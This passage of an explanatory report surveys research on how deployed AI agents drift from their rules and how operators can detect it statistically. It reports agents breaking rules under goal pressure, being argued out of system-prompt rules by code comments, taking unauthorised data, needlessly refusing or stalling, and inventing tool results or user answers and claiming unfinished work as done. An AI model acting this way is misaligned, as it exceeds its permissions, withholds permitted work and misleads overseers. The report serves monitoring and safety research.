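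The program-building task came with three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints.

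Rule loss accumulates here because each summary is based on the one before and nothing restores a missing rule, but the rate of loss is not constant. If every compaction removed 31% of the surviving rules, as the first one did, fewer than 0.1 of the three rules would remain on average after ten compactions, but about 1.1 did. Some models evidently keep a rule through many summaries, while others lose it at once. Runs also differ in how often they compact, so part of the rise in the average may come from a changing mix of models.

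In these runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not explain why they cheated. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could even cause the loss of rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions during the work. The next summary kept 81% of 269 instructions. It lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build by rereading its own files, but an instruction not to touch something usually exists only in the conversation. That explains how an agent's pass rate can stay steady while it stops following its user's wishes.

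### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest protection is to put rules in the system prompt, if the harness leaves that prompt out of compaction. When Chen did this, compaction caused no extra violations. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when the same rules came from the user, 45 from stored memory and 33 from a tool.

Users often give rules during the work, though, which an operator cannot put in the system prompt in advance. For these rules, Chen tested "constraint pinning", in which the harness stores each rule separately and copies it word for word into the context after every compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. It also reduced over-refusal, as agents completed 99% of permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

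The harness can pin a rule only if it recognises it as one, which is harder when a user only implies the rule. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes a separate extractor to find such side constraints. Salle and colleagues' results suggest that just asking the summarising model to preserve them is unreliable.

Violations also rose in Chen's tests, from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction without protection. For any single rule, however, the change is sudden, because the agent follows it until one summary leaves it out.

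### When a rule stands in the way of the goal

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) modified TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within a budget and other limits. They either extended the work beyond 50 steps or made the tools fail occasionally. Both changes reduced the share of constraints that the agents met, even though nobody had asked them to break any.

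Jiang and Tang then created direct conflicts between goals and rules in TravelPlanner, two other benchmarks and a medical scenario. For example, a user might need to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m. while the agent's rules forbid air travel. The table shows the average share of rule checks each agent passed and the share of tasks in which it reached the goal.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goal reached, low pressure | Goal reached, high pressure |
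| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure, and two reached the goal more often. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents break rules to succeed. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but some of its gain could come from proper refusals, because their measure of success also counts a well-explained refusal when a task is impossible. In the other three models, rule-following and success both fell, which looks more like ordinary failure on a harder task.

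They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models write better excuses. The evidence is thin. GPT-4o graded the excuses, including its own, and Llama-3-70B's rule-following fell the least even though its excuses scored higher than those of either Qwen model.

The trace of the Tokyo task shows how the change can happen. The agent first searched for trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. It tried again, confirmed that no permitted route would work, and booked a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, the agent reached the same conclusion but refused.

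Evidence that builds up gradually in this way can still produce a sudden change in action. Suppose an agent acts as though reaching the goal gains it 10 points and breaking the rule loses it 4. Reaching the goal by breaking the rule then gains it 6 points overall, so it keeps looking for a permitted route as long as it estimates the chance of finding one at above 60%. If two failed searches lower that estimate from 90% to 75% and then to 55%, the agent breaks the rule after the second search. If urgency raises the goal's value to 20 points, the threshold rises to 80% and the agent breaks the rule after the first search. If the goal is worth less than 4 points, the agent never breaks the rule.

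Jiang and Tang tested three remedies. One repeated the rules prominently in the prompt, and another had the agent review its own plan for violations. The third, which they call pressure isolation, kept urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the system that makes the plan. These are the shares of rule checks passed under high pressure:

| Remedy | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
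| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.8% | 54.5% | 46.8% |
| Rules repeated in prompt | 40.9% | 51.1% | Not reported |
| Agent reviews its plan | 33.4% | 52.9% | Not reported |
| Pressure isolation | 35.4% | 56.1% | 55.8% |

Isolation clearly helped Gemini but barely changed GPT-4o. For Qwen, Jiang and Tang report that it cut the fall in rule-following under pressure from 13.0 to 4.7 points, but mostly because rule-following under low pressure dropped from 45.8% to 40.1%. Repeating the rules worked better for Qwen and worse for GPT-4o, so operators would have to test each remedy on the model they use.

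### When code comments argue against the rule

Pressure can also come from text that an agent reads while it works. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues used simulated stock trading to study whether an agent keeps to the goal in its system prompt when its surroundings push it towards a different one. They found early signs that agents drift more easily from goals that conflict with values they learned in training.

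In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to programming. They gave GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a system prompt rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, followed by 12 coding requests in random order. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued for the opposite value, ranging from a colleague's tip to a warning about legal action. A program checked the new code for violations after each request. They ran each experiment ten times.

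GPT-5 mini changed the most. Under a rule to skip a repeated security check for speed, with comments in favour of security, its violation rate rose to 100% by the ninth request. It seldom broke the opposite rule, which required the check. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also resisted rules to export personal data or write passwords into the code once they received comments against those rules. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal records despite a rule protecting them, in response to comments that anonymising data had made a model less accurate.

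The finding is a concern even for operators who might welcome an agent that refuses to write passwords into code, because anyone who can edit the files can weaken an instruction in the system prompt. Saebo and colleagues did not test a remedy.

They list accumulated context as one likely cause, because violations tended to rise with each request. But an average over ten runs can hide sudden changes within each run, as weekly averages hid the separate steps in the Claude Code example. In the speed and security tests, Grok broke its rule at every step in one run and never in the others, so its 10% average matched none of the runs. Plotting each run separately would show whether agents alternate between following and breaking a rule or switch once and don't switch back.

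The rise could also have several causes. By the ninth request, an agent has read more comments, has a longer context and may have its own earlier violations in that context as examples. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving some agents the same amount of neutral text and clearing the earlier code for others.

### Overreach at the start of a task

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* that the most common kind of violation comes early in a session, which suggests that long sessions are not the main cause of broken rules. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks that an agent could finish within its authority, but in which an unauthorised shortcut looked useful. For example, an agent that needs only a contact record to draft an email might also search a manager's mailbox.

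The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting too much data near the start. A separate, smaller group of violations came later, when agents worked past the permitted time or plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised data on 54% of tasks and worked past the permitted time or plan on 20%. Unauthorised steps were seldom necessary, since 86% of the tasks were completed without them in at least one run by one of eight models.

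An agent that oversteps at the start of every task has a steady habit, although Cao and colleagues call this drift. Restarting the agent more often would not help. When agents overstep also depends partly on the test's design, because the researchers placed the temptations in the results of ordinary tool calls and kept only tasks on which trial agents had overstepped at least twice in eight runs.

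## How to detect a change in behaviour statistically

An operator can look for drift by giving an agent the same tasks at intervals, or by tracking how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Both methods can show a change when the agent has stayed the same, but for different reasons.

### Replaying fixed tasks and tracking live work

In a replay, the operator runs the agent on the same set of tasks every week or after every update, so a change in the mix of work cannot explain a different result. *RADE* (2026) proposes comparing two versions by the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to escalating. This statistic misses changes in the content of an answer, so the operator also needs to check correctness separately.

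Two replays of the same requests rarely agree on every one, even when the agent hasn't changed. If an agent refuses each of 40 borderline requests half the time, two replays will disagree on about 20 of them. The operator can replay the requests twice on the old version to see how much disagreement chance produces. The Procedural Drift Project's *Evaluation approach*, a plan for a student study, proposes measuring this as the probability that a repeated run differs from the agent's most common decision.

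Replays can also mislead when the test conditions differ from real use. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models scored higher in Codex than in a harness that offers only a command line, with gaps from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. A replay therefore has to use the same harness as the agent's users. Leaked answers can also distort the results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents could reach the answers to GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, through a file in the test folder and through copies online. An agent that finds such a route between two replays will seem to have improved. A replay that starts every task afresh also cannot reveal faults that need a long history or an idle session, such as the Claude Code caching bug.

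In live tracking, an agent's measured refusal rate can change because its work changes. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 1% of routine tasks and 6% of security tasks. If security tasks grow from 20% to 40% of its work, its overall refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%, although it treats each kind of task exactly as before. Weighting the two rates by the original mix brings the figure back to 2%. This correction works only for differences the operator has recorded. Users also change in ways that are harder to categorise, such as learning to reword requests the agent tends to refuse.

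If the replayed and live rates both change, the agent has probably changed. If only the live rate changes, the cause may be different work, different users or a condition that the replay leaves out.

### What to count

| Failure | Indicator | How to compute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-refusal | Wrongful stops | Authorised tasks that the agent needlessly declined, stalled on or escalated, divided by all authorised tasks |
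| Over-refusal | Caution gap | Completion rate on ordinary authorised tasks, minus the rate on matched tasks that only look risky |
| Over-tooling | Needless calls | Share of runs with any tool call, on a fixed set of questions that every version can answer without tools |
| Over-tooling | Calls per pass | Tool calls in runs that passed, divided by the number of passes |
| Confabulation | False completions | Claims of finished work that the final state contradicts, divided by all claims of finished work |
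| Confabulation | Invented results | Runs in which the agent made up a tool's output, divided by all runs in which the operator had removed that tool |

Several of these indicators would have revealed the change in the earlier 1,000-task example. The table could also include reads per edit, the ratio from the Claude Code audit, to detect when an agent makes too few tool calls.

An indicator of drift has to depend on what the agent does, but not every product sold as a drift detector meets this requirement. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector from Wang's own company that compares each user prompt with sample sentences about good and bad working habits. Its scores agreed fairly well with an LLM judge's labels (AUROC 0.83). But it scores the prompts, not the agent's actions, so two versions of an agent given the same prompts would get the same scores.

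### How many runs a comparison needs

Rare behaviours need many runs. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 2% of tasks, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 3%. The number of runs depends on two choices. The significance level is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the power is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With a 5% level and 80% power, each version needs

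n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and follow from those two choices. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 runs per version. With only 500 runs each, the operator would expect 10 refusals from one version and 15 from the other, a gap that often arises by chance. Larger changes take far fewer runs to detect. A rise from 2% to 4% needs about 1,100 runs per version, and a rise from 20% to 30% needs about 290.

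The formula assumes two separate samples. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed, because only those on which the versions differ provide evidence of a change. If the new version refuses everything the old one did plus another 1% of tasks, about 800 tasks are enough. Random variation makes the reduction smaller. If the new version refuses 2% of tasks that the old one accepted, but accepts 1% that the old one refused, the operator needs about 2,350.

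Measuring a change in pass rate also takes repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on their 500-task coding benchmark typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. They calculated that detecting a two-point improvement would take about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement would take 36, or 18,000 attempted tasks. The result of a single run can also depend heavily on one task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300.

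Checking more indicators produces more false alarms. If the six indicators in the table are independent, an operator who tests each one weekly at the 5% level has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in any given week.

### Watching a rate day by day

A live agent produces results continuously, so an operator would rather raise an alarm soon after a change than wait for 3,800 tasks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as tracking a statistic that summarises the results so far and raising an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms, but real changes take longer to detect.

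Suppose the agent gets 200 tasks a day and usually refuses 2% of them wrongly, or four a day on average. A three-sigma control chart raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 1.98, so the limit is 9.94 and the alarm goes off at 10 or more wrongful refusals.

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses over several days. Each day, the operator adds the number of refusals to a running total and subtracts 5, which is halfway between the four expected at 2% and the six expected at 3%. The total never goes below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it reaches 8. If the daily counts are 6, 7, 4, 8 and 8, the total goes 1, 3, 2, 5, 8 and the chart raises an alarm on the fifth day. The three-sigma chart would not have raised one, because no single day reached 10.

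Exact binomial probabilities give the following averages, with the cumulative total starting at zero:

| | Three-sigma chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm goes off when | A day has 10 or more refusals | The running total reaches 8 |
| Time to a false alarm if the rate stays at 2% | 134 days | 184 days |
| Time to an alarm after a rise to 3% | 12.4 days | 7.8 days |

For this shift, the cumulative-sum chart raises fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and is better at catching the rise. Each day, the three-sigma chart has a 0.75% chance of a false alarm before the rise and an 8.1% chance of catching it afterwards, so about one time in 12 it would still have missed the change after 30 days. Its false alarms are more frequent than the one in about 740 days expected on a bell curve, because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail.

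The simpler three-sigma chart can detect a large jump sooner than the cumulative-sum chart. If the rate rose to 6%, the agent would average 12 refusals a day, and the three-sigma chart would usually raise an alarm on the first day. The cumulative-sum chart would need 13 refusals that day to raise one. An operator can run both charts but will get more false alarms.

These figures assume that refusals are independent and that the operator knows the usual rate. Refusals often cluster, for example when one customer submits many similar tasks, which makes false alarms more common. The usual rate is also an estimate, and after 15 days, or 3,000 tasks, an observed rate of 2% could be off by about half a percentage point either way. If the true rate had been 2.5% all along, the three-sigma chart would give a false alarm about every 33 days.

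A detection threshold that suits one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes detection rules that were developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold on another measure caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues that were not drifting.

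Operators must also decide whether to update the baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows in simulations that a fixed baseline raises alarms when agents legitimately learn, while a baseline that follows recent behaviour can miss a harmful change if it happens slowly enough. Keeping the original baseline alongside a recent one at least lets operators see both kinds of change.

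### Measuring the mix of tools

*Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons. A shift in the mix of tools an agent calls is one visible sign of such a change, and a program can compute the mix from the tool names alone.

Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its calls across tools. If p is each tool's share of the calls, the entropy is H = −Σ p ln p. It is zero when every call goes to one tool and highest when all tools get equal use. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In this invented example, the agent starts searching the web much more and reading files much less:

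| Tool | Share of calls in January | Share of calls in February |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a file | 50% | 20% |
| Edit a file | 30% | 30% |
| Search the web | 20% | 50% |

The entropy is 1.03 nats in both months because the same three percentages have changed places. A distance between the two distributions does show the change. The simplest distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is (0.30 + 0 + 0.30)/2 = 0.30, so 30% of the calls have moved to another tool.

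Rabanser and colleagues use another distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to compare the actions in repeated runs of the same task. This is the entropy of the average of the two mixes minus the average of their entropies. Here it is 1.096 − 1.030 = 0.066 nats, or about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means identical mixes and 1 means no tool in common. Small samples give distances above zero by chance, so the operator needs a threshold. One way to set it is to shuffle the tasks between the two months many times and measure the distances that result. Neither entropy nor distance rises if the agent calls every tool twice as often, so the operator needs a separate indicator for the number of calls.

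*Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories*, from the open-source monitoring project Aegis, measured how the entropy of tool calls changed during retail and airline customer-service tasks. It compared the first four calls in each trajectory with the last four, so it could use only the 812 trajectories with at least eight calls. In 39.8% of these, entropy fell by at least 0.3 nats, which Aegis calls a collapse. On retail tasks, the collapse rate was 48.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28.1% for GPT-4o.

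In the clearest example, GPT-4o began by using four different tools and ended by looking up order details four times, so the entropy of its tool use fell from 1.386 to zero. This is not necessarily a fault, because an agent has to identify the customer before it can deal with their orders. Aegis does not claim that a narrower mix of tools causes failure.

Aegis also reports that agents either keep their range of tools or "fall off a cliff", with few cases in between. The short windows probably produce much of this pattern. A window of four calls can have only five entropy values, and the only possible drop between zero and 0.35 is 0.13. Entropy can also stay the same when an agent switches to entirely different tools. Aegis presents one trajectory as stable because its entropy was the same at both ends, but the first and last four calls had no tool in common.

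The analysis covers two old models and compares the beginning of a task with its end, so it can't show whether either agent changed over time. To detect such a change, an operator would compare the mix on similar tasks from different weeks.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* combines tool measures like these with others in a single score, the Agent Stability Index. Its 12 parts fall into four groups: consistency of responses (30% of the score), use of tools (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural boundaries (20%). The last group covers the length of outputs, new kinds of error and how often humans step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Each part is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. Drift is flagged when the overall score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

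According to the paper, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems but 50.6% in drifted ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows rather than from deployed agents. The researcher modelled how agents built on GPT-4 and Claude 3 models behave, so the simulation's assumptions determine how fast the agents drift, and its very small p-values are not evidence that those assumptions are right. The researcher discloses the simulation in the abstract, but the limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of 18 months, which a reader could easily take for field data.

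The comparison is also partly circular. The paper reports that drifted systems need more human intervention than stable ones, but human intervention is one of the 12 parts of the index it uses to classify systems as stable or drifted.

The individual measures are reasonable, but combining them into one index can hide a serious change. Each tool measure contributes about 8% of the index. In the simulation, a new system starts with an index of about 0.94. If two of its three tool measures fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the index would still be about 0.77, and no alarm would go off. An operator worried about needless tool use would learn more from a separate chart of tool calls.

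### What became more reliable, and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues use 12 metrics covering four dimensions, and keep most of them separate. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail.

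| Dimension | What it measures | Change in newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in result, actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, new formats and reworded instructions | Most models already cope well with failures and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration) and separates successes from failures (discrimination) | Calibration improved noticeably; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
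| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Clearly fewer violations in the latest models |

Overall reliability, which excludes safety, rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Princeton University's tracker shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. All 15 models were more consistent across runs in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them.

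An agent can score high on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. The tracker's lowest-ranked agent completed only 16.7% of tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 was the fifth highest. The results cover just two benchmarks with one harness each, and they compare different models instead of following one agent in use. An operator could still run the same metrics before and after an update, but better calibration or fewer violations wouldn't necessarily mean that the new version behaves more predictably from run to run.

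### Separating drift from variance

Many failures on long tasks may be due to chance instead of drift. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by dividing a model's errors into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which does not. Total error is bias² + variance, and they call variance's share of it "error-incoherence".

Suppose two agents each fail 20% of their runs on a set of 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 20 tasks, so all its error is bias. The second has a 20% chance of failing any task. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the second agent's error on each task is 0.20, of which 0.2² = 0.04 is bias and 0.16, or 80%, is variance. This agent will often succeed if it retries a failed task. A single run of the 100 tasks would give both agents about the same score.

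Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Variance made up a larger share of the error when tasks involved more reasoning or actions. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short runs of the same coding task. Runs with more actions than usual again had more variance, although their scores were similar.

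Bjarnason and colleagues' trajectories show how this can happen. In two runs of one coding task at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. It then searched a single file in one run, which failed, and a whole directory in the other, which succeeded. Another coding model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. It therefore solved over a third of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. An operator who ran each of those tasks once before an update and once after would see many results change by chance.

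Repeating a task several times at each date separates a real change in behaviour from chance variation. If an agent passes a task in six of ten runs in March and five of ten in May, chance easily explains the difference. If it goes from ten passes to two, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. In general, the operator compares the difference between dates with the spread among runs on the same date. Repeated runs can also show a trend within a long session. If the agent checks its work less often after step 50 in all ten runs of a task, that is a trend, but if it checks more often in some runs and less often in others, the runs are only spreading apart.

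The variance view has limits as an account of drift. Hägele and colleagues studied fixed models, so their results do not show how much an update changes behaviour. A bad habit that develops in every long run would count as bias, and a final score can't show when it began. They also chose tasks where they believed the training goal matched the intended one, and they warn that bias could dominate where the two differ. GPT-4o's sycophancy and GPT-5.1's false browser searches are probably examples of such a mismatch. Variance can also drift. An agent that used to accept a request every time and now refuses it half the time has changed, even if its overall refusal rate stays the same because it accepts other requests more often.

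### When the judge changes instead of the agent

An LLM judge's mistakes become part of any rate it measures. If the true refusal rate is r, and the judge catches a share s of refusals and wrongly flags a share f of other runs, the measured rate is sr + f(1 − r). Suppose the true rate is 2% and the judge catches 90% of refusals. The result then depends heavily on its false flags:

| Judge's false flags | Measured rate if the true rate is 2% | Measured rate if the true rate is 3% |
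| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

Replacing the first judge with the second raises the measured rate by one point, slightly more than a real increase from 2% to 3% does. The judge could change without the operator's knowledge if the provider updates the model behind it. More frequent alarms on the control chart would then reflect the change in the judge.

The gap between two kinds of judge can be much larger. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers' decisions on whether to accept agents' code gave scores about 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's. An operator who switched from automated tests to human review halfway through a series would see a large drop in scores even if the agent had not changed.

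If the operator knows s and f, they can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(s − f). But f is hard to measure when it is small. Telling a 1% false-flag rate from 2% takes about 2,300 human-labelled runs for each judge. The correction also fails if the agent's new style changes the judge's error rates, for example because the agent now describes its failures more confidently.

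It is easier to use one fixed version of the judge and, before replacing it, score the same old trajectories with both it and its replacement. The difference between their rates shows how much the switch alone would change the charted rate, and people need to read only the cases where the judges disagree to see which was right. After an update to the agent, people should also label a sample of old and new trajectories, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new ones.

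A measure can change even if it doesn't use a judge. The Princeton team found that its formula for outcome consistency wrongly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for a task that an agent passed in four of five runs. Comparing an old score with a new one would make the agent seem more consistent even if its behaviour hadn't changed, so the old runs have to be rescored with the new formula.

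## What monitoring of deployed agents has found and what it costs

OpenAI now tests new ChatGPT models on conversations that real users had with an older one, a method it calls deployment simulation. Its researchers pick a random user message from recent traffic, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. LLM judges then count the known kinds, and the share of replies containing each one is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is live, the same judges score its real replies to check how accurate the forecast was.

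Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of them.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented or misreported tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stated as fact something its reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
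| Claimed to have finished work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presented uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Asked for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Falsely claimed to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

False reports about tools tripled, from about one reply in 1,500 to one in 480, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The prediction was based on conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2, so the cause was probably the model rather than a change in what people asked. Needless confirmation, a mild form of over-refusal, fell by more than half. None of the 20 categories covers outright refusals of legitimate requests.

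The rate of statements the model had reason to think untrue was forecast to fall by about half, but it rose by a fifth.

### How far the forecasts can be trusted

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might have been forecast as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the least accurate forecast underestimated the rate of false browser searches by a factor of 21.

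Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", a test set built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The other method assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better, largely because many rates barely changed.

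The result of 12 out of 13 covers only behaviours that turned out to change, which nobody can know before release. A developer needs to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true, and that depends on what the forecast is compared with. If GPT-5.4's forecast rates are compared with GPT-5.2's real ones, eight differ by at least 1.5 times, and only five of those changes went in the forecast direction. When Williams and colleagues judged direction, they compared simulated replies from both models, which cancels errors common to the two simulations. Their figures for harmful content over three releases include 12 forecast changes of at least 1.5 times, and 10 of those went in the forecast direction. A developer should therefore simulate the old model as well as the new one.

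Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again, some rates were far from the real ones, though they should have matched. They suspect the cause was a difference between their software and ChatGPT's live system, and they have since fixed it. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

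They also found that rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use, so one week of traffic is a poor baseline. For a typical behaviour, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated system prompts while each model was in use.

### Replaying an agent's work

These results mostly cover conversations, because the researchers left out OpenAI's coding agent Codex, business accounts, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. Agent tasks are harder to replay because a task can involve hundreds of tool calls, the files have usually changed since, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

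In a separate test, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given Codex and used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. With full access, the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that date, results of earlier tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

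Misbehaviour rates in the simulated GPT-5.4 runs were close to those in the agent's real work. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but the published results don't compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

### What other records of real use show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of when a deployed agent stops. It covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions and nearly a million tool calls that other companies' agents made through Anthropic's API. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times Claude stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to ask for approval before acting. Of the times users interrupted Claude, 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

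Anthropic acknowledges that some of Claude's questions may have been unnecessary, so these figures can't serve as an over-refusal rate. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat while the number of users doubled. New users with different projects could have caused that fall without any change in Claude. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to study how people use Claude Code rather than how often it fails.

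These measurements did not guarantee an early warning. Anthropic published the autonomy study in February 2026, but when complaints about Claude Code began in March, the company could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an LLM judge to look for false claims in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own work. The researchers counted an agent as overselling if its messages would leave a reasonable user believing that the work was more complete or better tested than the record showed. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, the overselling was severe, meaning that it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

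In one session, an agent had to interview a user about a planned feature, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented a choice for each one, recorded the choices as the user's decisions and saved them for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 100 sessions and had a second model argue against every severe finding. If the process still wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions, more than half of the 1.8% would be mistakes. The researchers also warn against comparing models, because each model had done different work. The 1.8% can't be compared with OpenAI's figure of about 0.26% for unfinished work either, because OpenAI's figure is a share of single replies and a coding session contains many.

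### The gaps NIST identified

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has collected the problems people meet when monitoring AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants, and divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Behavioural drift belongs mainly to functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended.

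For functionality, they name these gaps and barriers:

- Operators have no settled way to choose a baseline, or to decide how large a departure from it should trigger a review.
- Drift and declining performance are hard to detect.
- Live work seldom comes with correct answers to check against, and people who could supply them are slow and expensive.
- Some changes appear only after long tracking, which requires extra logging.
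- Tools for comparing models systematically are lacking.

In every category, monitoring methods also lack trusted standards, companies share little information about incidents, and qualified staff are hard to find. Participants had not settled how often to monitor (one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?") or who should do it.

Rao and colleagues recorded opinions and did not measure how common or costly each problem is. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before most of the monitoring described above. OpenAI has since shown that a developer can build a baseline from its own traffic, but a company running one agent has far fewer records and nobody to label them.

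### Logging, checking and false alarms

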